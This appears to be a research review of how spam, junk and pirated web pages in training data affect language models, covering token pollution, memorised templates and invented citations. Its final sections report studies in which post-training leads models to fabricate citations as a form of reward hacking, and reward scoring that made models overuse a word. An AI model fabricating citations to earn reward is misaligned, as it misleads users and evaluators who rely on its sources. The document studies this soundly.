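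Much of the disagreement is about how easily a model can recognise junk. Random strings are obvious after a word or two, and Mohri and colleagues suspect that large models learn to treat them separately from real text. They proved that, in a much simpler linear model, junk does no lasting damage if the model has enough capacity and can tell the kinds of text apart perfectly from their inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk biographies don't meet the second condition until someone adds a tag.

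One detail of the shuffled-page experiment supports this explanation. The model trained with added shuffled pages did better on average over whole pages, but had no advantage on the first token, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the words are in order. A source tag would provide that information from the start.

Longer training seems to help more when the other text contains little that the model can learn. The junk biographies hardly ever repeated, so the model could not store much about them, and more training recovered most of the lost knowledge. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the other text was full of useful patterns, which took up the small model's capacity however long it trained. This explanation is an inference from two separate experiments, but if it is right, template spam should take up little capacity, because a model needs to learn the template only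 once.

Model size matters in both kinds of experiment. If a filter kept only 13% of a crawl's tokens, as the RefinedWeb rules did, but kept every page that mentions a certain fact, that fact would be 7.7 times as frequent in the filtered text. By the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured, a model trained on the unfiltered text would have to be about six times as large as one trained on the filtered text to learn the fact.

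The experiments also measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, while Mohri and colleagues measured average loss, which rare facts barely affect. If a fact comes up once in a million tokens, and the probability a model gives the right answer falls from nearly 1 to 1 in 20,000, the model's average loss rises by only about 0.00001. So a model trained on unfiltered text could have the lowest loss and still know fewer obscure facts.

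Mohri and colleagues also ran three simple benchmarks, on everyday physical problems, easy school science and social situations. The results were noisier but showed roughly the same trends. The researchers did not turn their models into assistants or test them for honesty, invented citations or a spammy writing style. Their sample dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the fluent machine-written text that content farms now publish.

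### False text that looks good

Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks just like good text to harm even a large, well-trained model. If enough pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model will learn that. More capacity won't help if nothing distinguishes those pages from accurate ones.

Peng and Jin's tests on image classifiers show why consistent errors are worse than random ones. They trained classifiers on small photographs in ten classes and gave some of them wrong labels. In one version, they chose each wrong label at random. In the other, they gave every mislabelled photograph from a class the same wrong label.

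| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

When a third of the labels were wrong, the correct label was still the most common one for each class, whether the errors were consistent or random, and accuracy was similar in both cases. When half were wrong, a consistent error was as common as the correct label, so the classifier could not learn which was right. With random errors, the correct label was still about nine times as common as any one wrong label.

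The wrong publication year for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* is a consistent error, and longer training would probably just make the model more confident in it.

Mohri and colleagues give a simple theory of when a filter would help. They assume that a large model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If a share *p* of that text is correct, filtering changes the share to

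p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)ρ),

where ρ is the fraction of false pages that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct pages that it keeps. A filter helps only if ρ is below 1. Suppose that a thousand bait pages give the wrong year for the novel and five pages give the right one. If the filter removes 97% of the bait pages but also half of the accurate ones, 30 wrong pages and 2.5 correct ones remain on average, so the correct share rises from 0.5% to only about 8%. A large model might do better than this if it learned that pages with "free PDF" in the title are unreliable about dates, but the theory doesn't include that possibility.

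The team briefly checked how much false text Common Crawl contains. They searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. They found an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting pages per question in astronomy, and 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics. In world religions, they found no contradicting pages. But these are subjects that many people write about accurately, unlike an obscure novel.

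## What traces does spam leave in a model's vocabulary and style?

Spam has left its clearest trace in the vocabulary of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. A vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. Hundreds of GPT-4o's roughly 200,000 tokens are phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. Within days of the release, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, noticed that most of the longest Chinese tokens came from such sites, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*. The evidence that spam affects a model's style is much weaker.

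### How frequent phrases become tokens

Developers build the vocabulary before pretraining, from a sample of text that may differ from the final corpus. Most use byte-pair encoding:

1. A program splits the text into chunks, usually at spaces, and splits each chunk into bytes, the units in which computers store characters.
2. It counts every pair of neighbouring units and merges the most frequent pair into a new token.
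3. It counts again and makes the next merge, until the vocabulary reaches the size that the developer wants.

Suppose a tiny sample contains "free" ten times, "tree" four times and "fresh" three times. The most frequent pair is "r" and "e", which occurs 17 times, so the program first creates "re". It then creates "ree", which occurs 14 times, and "free", which occurs ten times. After these three merges, "free" is a single token, while "fresh" is still in four pieces.

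The program numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number means the string was very common in the sample. The program does not check whether a common string is useful.

Spam phrases enter a tokenizer's vocabulary more easily in Chinese than in English because Chinese has no spaces between words. The tokenizer can merge a Chinese phrase such as the one for "watch online" into one token. In English, the space keeps "free" and "download" separate however often they occur together. An English vocabulary without spam phrases is therefore poor evidence that the English text was free of spam.

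GPT-4o's longest tokens have different themes in different languages. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* describes a comparison by Henry Luo, a researcher in Hong Kong. The longest Russian tokens are about government and public institutions, and many of the longest Japanese ones are ways to say "thank you".

### The Chinese tokens in GPT-4o

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had twelve native speakers label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. The labellers searched for each token on Google, because many look innocent. "Green grass", for example, is the name of a well-known pornographic app. They marked 773 of the tokens with three or more characters as polluted:

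| Category | Tokens | Share of tokens with three or more characters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% | "everyday lottery" |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% | "green grass" |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% | "watch online" |
| Anomalous | 34 | 2.1% | "leave something for the master" |
| Online games | 14 | 0.8% | "Legend private server" |
| All | 773 | 46.6% | |

The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure, with pornography and gambling making up "more than 23%" of tokens with more than two characters. That figure seems to include two-character tokens as well, since an appendix lists labels for 3,920 tokens with two or more characters, of which 912, or 23.3%, fall into one of the five polluted categories. The 46.6% figure excludes two-character tokens, which are mostly ordinary words. Subtracting one set from the other suggests that about 6% of the two-character tokens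 are polluted.

GPT-4o handles polluted tokens badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to explain each token and to repeat it, it explained 88.0% of normal tokens correctly but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and repeated 96.0% of normal tokens but 54.2% of polluted ones. OpenAI's later models with the same vocabulary did similarly poorly. GPT-4.1, for example, repeated 51.7% of the polluted tokens.

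The older GPT-4 Turbo repeated every phrase. Its vocabulary splits each one into several ordinary tokens, so it can copy the phrase piece by piece. But it explained only 72.2% of the phrases, compared with 86.1% of normal tokens, so GPT-4o probably failed to explain some of them because they are obscure. GPT-4o's failures to repeat phrases are better evidence of a problem with the tokens.

A model has to learn what each token means from text that contains it. GPT-4o processes the Chinese phrase for "everyday lottery" as one token, so if that token was rare in training, what the model learned about the separate words for "every day" and "lottery" doesn't help much.

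### Other vocabularies

For other models, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to do the labelling. It flagged far fewer tokens:

| Vocabulary | Flagged tokens | Share of tokens with three or more characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
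| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.0% |

The difference between GPT-4o and the Chinese developers' models is probably larger than the table suggests, because many of the tokens flagged in the Chinese models aren't spam. DeepSeek's include "sexual disease" and "play game". GLM4's include recipe instructions, such as heating vegetable oil, which are a sign of repetitive text rather than gambling sites. Qwen's do include real lottery and casino phrases.

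The zero for GPT-4 is weak evidence that its vocabulary was built from clean text, because the vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Meta made Llama 3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to 100,000 from GPT-4's. Llama 3's has only about 104 Chinese tokens of three or more characters, so GPT-4's can't have more than that.

A vocabulary can also reveal spam in a corpus. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) compares the tokens that byte-pair encoding produces from samples of Chinese corpora. The tokens found only in OSCAR, the older Common Crawl corpus, include "Perfect World prequel download" and "Perfect World TXT download". *Perfect World* is the title of a popular Chinese novel and of a game, and TXT is a common format for novels. Download-bait pages repeat phrases like these, although a site with a real copy would use them too.

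### Estimating the spam behind the tokens

Zhang and colleagues tried to work backwards from a token's number to the amount of spam in the text. They relied on Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. A token's number is close to a rank, so they fitted the relationship

F(i) = A × i^b,

where *i* is the token's number, F(*i*) is its frequency, and *A* and *b* come from open corpora whose frequencies they could count. They then estimated the polluted share of the Chinese text as

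R = Σ F(i)S(i) over polluted tokens / Σ F(i)S(i) over all Chinese tokens,

where S(*i*) is the token's length in bytes.

On mC4, Google's multilingual counterpart to C4, the method gave a polluted share of 3.13%, while a direct count gave 2.14%. The estimate was about 50% too high, but roughly the right size. Both figures cover only the phrases themselves, so the pages that contain them must make up a larger share of the corpus.

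Not all of those pages are spam. One page from a Chinese news site in mC4 is mostly normal text, with gambling and adult phrases at the top and bottom. The name of one lottery game, which is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, appears 67 times on the page. A quality classifier that scores whole pages might keep this one because of the article. An extraction program might remove the phrases, since they sit where the menus and footers it removes usually are.

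The team estimated how much of GPT-4o's Chinese text relates to one Japanese pornographic actress, whose Chinese name is token number 185,946. By their formula, the name alone makes up 0.000085% of that text. They then measured what share of the text on pages about her is her name, and concluded that such pages make up 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data. This implies that her name is about one part in 6,000 of the text on those pages.

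To check this estimate, they mixed pages about the actress into the Pile, an open corpus, until they made up 0.5% of it. Byte-pair encoding then gave her name the token number 181,497, close to its number in OpenAI's vocabulary. Other shares of these pages gave clearly different numbers. But the Pile is mostly English, so the test measured the pages as a share of text in all languages, while the original estimate was for Chinese text alone. If a tenth of OpenAI's text was Chinese, 0.5% of the whole would be 5% of the Chinese part, so the estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

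Zhang and colleagues also report that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", but they seem to have misread their own formula. "Hello" is token number 188,633, so the formula gives the two almost the same frequency. Nearly all of the 2.6 comes from weighting by length, because the name has five characters and "hello" has two. It would still be odd for the name to be as common as "hello".

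### Did the model train on the spam?

All of these estimates describe the text used to build the vocabulary, and GPT-4o may have trained on cleaner text. A developer could build a vocabulary from a rough sample of the web, then clean the corpus without changing the vocabulary. The spam phrases would remain as tokens but would hardly ever appear in training. OpenAI has not clarified this, and it did not answer questions from MIT Technology Review before the magazine published its 2024 article, which the AI Incident Database has archived.

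GPT-4o has trouble repeating the phrases, which supports this explanation. If the phrases had made up several percent of its Chinese training text, it should handle them better than most ordinary words.

Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the phrases were common in pretraining and missing from post-training. As evidence, they point out that GPT-4o often responds to one polluted token with another, as if it had learned that they go together. But post-training data must also lack many rare ordinary words, and GPT-4o can usually repeat those. A model might also confuse barely trained tokens because it has learned too little about them to tell them apart.

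OpenAI published the parameters of two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, which allows a more direct test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* confirms that their vocabulary extends GPT-4o's. Two people have looked for the spam tokens in these models, and their results seem to conflict.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined the last layer of gpt-oss-120b, a table with one row of numbers for each token. The model uses these rows to decide which token to write next. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks such a table into directions, ordered by strength. Miyashita scored each token by how much it contributes to the strong ones:

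score(v) = Σ S_k × |U_vk|,

where *S_k* is the strength of direction *k*, and *U_vk* measures how much token *v* contributes to it. The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens that stand for no text at all scored about 0.63, and a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scored about 0.87. By this measure, the model has hardly more use for the spam than for empty slots. The results are preliminary, and Miyashita has not yet tested the score against lists of known faulty tokens.

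Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the table that GPT-oss uses to turn each input token into numbers. About 936 tokens, mostly reserved tokens and stray bytes, had very small numbers, probably because they never occurred in training. Many Chinese spam phrases had unusually large numbers. A reader of the post objected that many things affect the size of these numbers, so it can't prove that a token occurred in training.

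In the same post, Finke reported asking models in the GPT-5 and gpt-oss families to translate 50 Chinese tokens. All the models recognised a phrase about watching explicit videos for free, which they could hardly have done without some training on it, but they failed on many of the other tokens. The models were more likely to recognise phrases that had more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (a correlation of 0.448). GitHub hosts some spam but also lists of banned phrases for moderators, so a model could have learned some spam phrases from those lists.

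The two results are consistent if the spam phrases were rare but present in the training data. OpenAI probably removed most of the Chinese spam after building the vocabulary. If so, the polluted tokens are good evidence of spam on the Chinese web and of a carelessly built vocabulary, but not of how much spam the model trained on.

Repetition in ordinary text can produce useless tokens too. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines the vocabularies of coding models. In StarCoder2, 44% of the barely trained tokens come from variable names. The paper traces many of these to large software projects that made up too much of the text used to build the vocabulary.

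The wasted space is trivial. Each token in gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 numbers in each of the two tables, so 773 tokens use about 4.5 million of the model's roughly 120 billion parameters.

### Lottery phrases in the middle of a task

Barely trained tokens might matter more if a model produces them by accident. In early 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began to report Chinese gambling phrases in its messages and code. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted one example on OpenAI's developer forum in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, and others added their own. In a log from 20 February, GPT-5.3-Codex discusses software tests in Japanese, then writes an Armenian word and a phrase about winning the lottery every day just before it runs a command.

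Another user reported the same from GPT-5.2-Chat, and *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes it in GPT-5.4. Most of the phrases appear where the model should be calling a tool (another program it can use), and in some cases the call then fails. The user with the Japanese log saw the problem only in long sessions, and not at all on the same task with an older Codex model. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes lottery phrases added after otherwise normal progress reports.

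The lottery phrases seem to come from a fault in which the model picks tokens that it has barely learned to use. It gives these tokens almost no probability in ordinary text, but may give them more at an unusual point, such as the switch from an answer to a command. Some users concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on gambling advertisements or was testing covert advertising, but the phrases are mixed with unrelated words in Thai, Armenian and other languages, and they don't form advertisements.

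That explanation is a guess. OpenAI's support staff asked for examples in the first thread but gave no cause. Forum posts also can't show how common the problem is, since people with normal output don't post about it. If the guess is right, though, spam in the text used to build a vocabulary can cause problems even for a model trained on very little spam.

### Memorised templates

Boilerplate can leave a different trace, because models memorise repeated text. Lee and colleagues found memorised text even in what models wrote without a prompt. A model may also memorise the form of a repeated text without its details, which a search for exact copies will miss.

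In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) tested how often OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3, reproduces its training text. They took passages from the 50,000 most common in a sample of that text and compared the model's continuations with the originals. The model reproduced 5.3% of the passages exactly. The figure rose to 6.4% when a continuation only had to match the original's sequence of parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective. These passages were heavily repeated, so the rates would be lower for the training text as a whole.

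In the extra cases, the model often replaced words with synonyms or changed the numbers. For example, one property listing gives the average industrial rent in Peterson as $5.94 per square foot, and $5.63 for one class of building. OLMo-7B wrote the same two sentences but gave $13.92 both times and changed the class of building.

One would expect this from a model trained on template pages, because the fixed wording appears on every page while each rent appears on only one or a few. A model trained on many copies of the *A Winter at Carrow Mill* template could similarly learn to write the sales pitch for any novel, with a made-up year and page count. However, Shaib and colleagues did not separate spam from other repeated text, and property listings can be honest.

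### Where a model's style comes from

Chatbots and many marketing pages are known for lists, tidy headings and a promotional tone. Some evidence traces chatbots' sentence patterns to pretraining, but it doesn't show that they learned their style from marketing pages in particular.

Shaib and colleagues looked for syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur across many texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template but only one word. The team asked nine models to summarise film reviews. About 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one common six-word template, compared with 46% of summaries by people.

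Length explains part of this difference, since longer summaries have more room for templates. Per word, GPT-4o and OLMo-7B used templates about as often as people did (0.041 compared with 0.040), while Llama 3 70B used them almost four times as often. In medical reviews, which follow a strict format, people used templates nearly as often as the models did.

The training data for OLMo-7B is public, so the team could search it for the source of the model's templates. They found 75% of the templates among the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of the pretraining text, compared with 34% of other sequences. After only 4 billion tokens of training, the model was already much better at predicting text that fits the templates than other text.

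Shaib and colleagues conclude that the templates come from pretraining and that post-training doesn't overwrite them. They seem right about where the model learned the templates, but that doesn't explain why an assistant uses some of them so often. The templates are also common in English generally, so finding them in a web corpus doesn't show whether they came from spam, news or novels.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models show why the distinction matters. They mentioned goblins far too often, and besthub.dev's *Why GPT‑5 Models Keep Talking About Goblins* summarises how engineers traced the habit to post-training. A "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those with the word "goblin". When the engineers compared pairs of answers in which only one had a monster word, the reward system scored that one higher in 76.2% of cases. The habit then spread to answers given without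 the Nerdy personality.

The models must have learned the word "goblin" in pretraining, and it surely appears in the corpus, but the rewards made them overuse it. Rewards could also have made models overuse lists and sales language that they first learned in pretraining.

The amount of marketing text in a corpus also suggests that pretraining data alone doesn't explain how often assistants write lists. Wettig and colleagues classified 3.1% of their cleaned corpus as listicles and 11.5% as product pages, which is enough for a model to learn both forms. But a base model adapts to the text it is given, and should continue a history essay as an essay. If an assistant answers half of all questions with a list, something has raised the rate far above 3.1%, and rewards for answers that look clear and helpful are an obvious candidate. This is an inference, because neither the goblin investigation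 nor Shaib and colleagues tested where lists or a promotional tone come from.

A model's wording also depends on its task. One of OLMo-7B's summaries calls a film "a must-see", which sounds like an advertisement, but the model was asked to summarise film reviews, and reviewers write like that too.

A strong trace of a style inside a model doesn't mean that the model will write in that style. Miyashita found that the most tightly grouped tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, are English words printed with the long "s" of the eighteenth century, presumably from scanned books. Post-training left this layer almost unchanged, yet Gemma answers questions in modern English. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita found groups of tokens too offensive to publish, both before and after post-training. So post-training doesn't necessarily erase such traces, but it can still determine how a model writes.

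The two explanations can also combine. DCLM's classifier favours pages that resemble chatbot conversations, and a growing share of new websites is machine-written. A new model can therefore pick up an assistant's style in pretraining, from text that another assistant wrote or that a filter selected because it resembles an assistant's writing. Comparing such a model before and after its own post-training would understate the importance of post-training, because the base model already shows some effects of another model's post-training.

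## Do spam and piracy pages cause invented citations?

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist, or give a real work the wrong authors, year or link. Download-bait pages contain some of the same errors, so training on them could plausibly make a model invent more citations, but this is still only a hypothesis. Models seem to invent citations mainly because some works rarely appear in their training data, and because post-training encourages them to cite anyway.

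### The hypothesis and how to test it

A download-bait page names a real book but often gets its details wrong, as in the invented page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill*. Other sites copy lists of books from shops and catalogues, and a badly written script can pair one book's title with the next book's author. A model trained on enough pages of either kind might learn false references.

A language model might copy false citations from spam and piracy pages. If it memorises the wrong year for a novel from one of these pages, it will give that year whenever it cites the book. Alternatively, because the author, year and link on these pages often have nothing to do with the title, the model might learn that a reference only has to look right. It would then make up details even for works that the pages never mention.

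An experiment could test whether models copy false details from bait pages or pick up a general habit of inventing references. Researchers would find the bait pages in an open corpus, such as the one behind Olmo 3, and train three models on data that differs only in those pages. The first model's data would include the original pages, the second's would replace them with ordinary text, and the third's would include them with their details corrected. The researchers would then ask each model for references to books on the bait pages and to works that the pages never mention. Copying would reproduce the pages' own errors, and only for the books they cover, while a habit would increase errors for both groups of works. If the corrected pages increased errors as much as the originals did, the false details would not be the cause.

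Researchers could more easily test for copying alone by collecting false references from a model with public training data, then searching that data for the same errors.

A search of papers published since October 2025 found no experiment of either kind, though one may exist.

The kinds of references that models invent are some evidence against copying from bait pages. Those pages advertise books, films and programs, while most studies of invented citations ask for journal articles, conference papers or court cases. Models also invent federal court opinions, which spammers have little reason to offer as free downloads. Bait pages need real titles because people search for them, but many invented references have titles that nobody ever used. This evidence doesn't rule out a habit learned from bait pages, because a habit could spread from books to articles and court cases.

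### How often models invent references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields without letting them search the web. A program compared their 69,557 references with three databases and gave each a score out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main analysis counts a reference as real if it scores at least 80, and a more lenient analysis lowers the threshold to 65.

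| Model | Invented, strict test | Invented, lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

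The lenient figures are probably more accurate. Naser had another model look up 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were genuine. By the lenient count, the models tested invented between 9% and 24% of their references. Most of them are the cheaper models in their families, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

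Newer models don't always do better than older ones. Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-5 mini did much better than GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than its predecessor on both tests.

Naser also asked each question three times. References that a model gave at least twice were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. The gap was even larger for agreement between models. Titles that three or more models produced were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles from a single model.

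Most false references seem to be new each time. If models were copying them from pages that appear all over the web, the same ones should recur, and different models should share them. The lack of repetition is good evidence against copying as the main source of false titles. It is weaker evidence about false details, because a reference with the right title and authors but the wrong year scores 80 and counts as real. The audit therefore could not detect a model that had copied a wrong year from a bait page.

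Models that can search the web make a different kind of error, citing web addresses that do not work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the addresses that ten such systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The deep-research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and gave an average of 113 addresses per question.

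Most of these addresses probably never existed, but the archive is incomplete and may well lack the throwaway domains that spammers use. A model could therefore have copied some of the links from spam. The percentages also aren't comparable with Naser's, because they are shares of addresses rather than references.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues counted every address that failed, including links to real pages that had since disappeared. The share of failed addresses was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell below 1% for all three when the models could check links with a tool and correct their answers. So a developer can remove most broken links without changing the training data.

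### Works that the training text rarely mentions

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested whether GPT-4.1 makes fewer mistakes when citing papers that are mentioned more often in its training text. Outsiders can't count those mentions, so Niimi used each paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a stand-in.

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without using search. Niimi then looked up all 100 references by hand and gave each one 2 points if it was completely correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the paper didn't exist. References with more citations than the median of 818 averaged 1.25 points, and the rest averaged 0.73.

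That comparison is partly circular, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations and presumably ends up in the lower group. A second result, from 81 papers that do exist, avoids this problem. GPT-4.1's version of the reference was closer to the real one when the paper had more citations, with a correlation of 0.75 between closeness and the logarithm of the citation count.

Niimi's longer version of the study, revised in 2026 as *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analysed the same 100 references in more detail. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 had some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Accuracy began to rise steeply at about 90 citations, and every paper in the group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly had at least 1,248. These thresholds are rough, since they come from one model, one field and a small sample.

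The model's titles and first authors improved early, while its co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. This is probably because people who discuss a paper online usually give only its title and first author. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents (2026)* reviews earlier studies that found a similar pattern, in which titles were the most accurate part and DOIs, the codes that identify papers, were the least.

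The year was an exception. Among the partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 was no more likely to get it right for a famous paper than for an obscure one. Niimi suspects that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular. A wrong year is weak evidence that a model has learned from bait pages, because GPT-4.1 gives wrong years even for computer science papers with thousands of citations, whose correct dates must appear on many pages.

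One of Niimi's examples shows how a model can build a false reference out of accurate text. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model gave a 2010 paper by P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan and two others, entitled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and placed it in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. (CLV is customer lifetime value.)

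No such paper exists, but parts of the citation resemble those of real papers. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a 2007 paper with Vijay Mahajan about emotions and product preferences. The title of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee also begins "RFM and CLV: Using" but ends differently. The journal is real and published a 2008 paper on marketing and the web. GPT-4.1 seems to have made up the rest of the title and the volume and page numbers.

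A model could produce this reference after training only on accurate bibliographies. It would have learned which names, phrases and journals are common in marketing research, but not which ones appear together in a real reference. We can't rule out that a bad page contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's training data.

This kind of mixing can happen even with famous papers. Ian Goodfellow and the same group of co-authors published two very similar papers on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, in 2014 and 2020. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors but added a phrase to the title that would suit a review article, and dated the paper 2023. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes related mistakes outside citations, in which models confuse two similar scientists despite correctly answering separate questions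 about them.

Naser's results also fit an explanation based on rarity. By the strict test, models invented 26.6% of references in AI and language processing, a field with many free papers and blog posts, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where more papers are behind paywalls. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn rarer facts.

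If rarity is the main problem, pirate libraries may help more than they hurt. Their catalogues presumably get most titles and authors right, and would give a model more chances to learn them, as would the bibliographies in the books. Nobody seems to have measured this either.

### Why accurate text still leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model can be expected to make errors even if all its training text is true. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. A journal article's starting page number is a similar fact.

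Suppose the training text answers *N* questions of this kind, and let *s* be the share of those answers that are the only one to their question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%, and has a δ near zero.

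If a corpus has 100 million references, all correct, and 20 million are to works that appear in the corpus only once, then *s* is 0.2. If an article can start on any of 1,001 pages, there are 1,000 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.002. The third is about 0.015. A well-calibrated model would therefore give the wrong starting page at least 18% of the time, on questions as varied as those in its training text.

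The citation errors may involve works missing from the corpus rather than works that appear once. The number of works that appear once helps indicate how many are missing. A birdwatcher who sees many species only once in a week has probably missed many others, and a corpus with many works that appear only once is probably missing many too. The model has no way to know on which page those missing articles start.

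Bibliographies hardly ever contain "I don't know", so a base model, which imitates its training text, is unlikely to write it in place of a citation. A model that always gave that answer would make no errors, but it would be very poor at predicting text, which is what pretraining trains it to do. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that errors are inevitable in a finished assistant, because post-training could teach it to give that answer instead of guessing.

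Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes perfectly accurate training text, so it gives a minimum error rate. False text should raise that rate. They list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of errors, citing studies in which models repeated errors from their training data, but they don't calculate how much false text adds.

The effect of bait pages probably depends on how much accurate text exists about the same book. A thousand pages with the wrong year can outweigh a handful of accurate pages, but not many thousands of them. If there are no accurate pages, the model would have had to guess the year anyway, so a bait page mostly replaces one wrong answer with another. Copying should therefore add the most errors to citations of moderately obscure books. This is an inference from the theory, and none of the studies above tested it. Niimi's papers were in computer science, and Naser did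 not ask specifically for books.

### What post-training adds

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models keep guessing after post-training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who reward models in the same way teach them to guess.

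*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measures how post-training affects citations. Reward hacking means that a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Citations make an answer look well supported, and a grader who doesn't check them can't tell real ones from fake ones.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. The study used three families of open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each family includes a base model and the same model after each of three stages of post-training: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and the final release.

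Every model answered 900 questions, 300 each from US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real but obscure ones, and 100 had no correct citation. The models had no search tool. They answered each question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers in total.

The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation under two of those prompts.

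| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 15.8% | 39.5% |
| The question and a request for at least two citations | 2.5% | 68.9% |

Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate far more. A longer answer leaves more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. That prompt raised the figure for post-trained models only to 47.1%, so length alone can't explain the increase.

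For real but obscure works, Naboulsi estimates that the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final models. The four models in each family come from the same pretraining run, so they were all trained on the same spam. Bait pages may affect the base model's fabrication rate, but they can't explain a rise that happened after pretraining.

The low figures for base models are misleading, though, because base models seldom cite anything. Only 5% to 21% of their answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for post-trained models. Among answers with a citation, the gap is much smaller. Naboulsi's counts imply that at least 30% of these answers from base models included a fabricated citation, compared with about 52% to 58% of those from post-trained models. The post-trained models' answers also tended to contain more citations, which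 gave them more chances to include a false one.

Pretraining and post-training most likely both contribute to invented citations. Pretraining leaves a model with patchy knowledge of the literature, and post-training makes it cite far more often than that knowledge can support. If spam and piracy pages contribute at all, it would be by making that knowledge worse.

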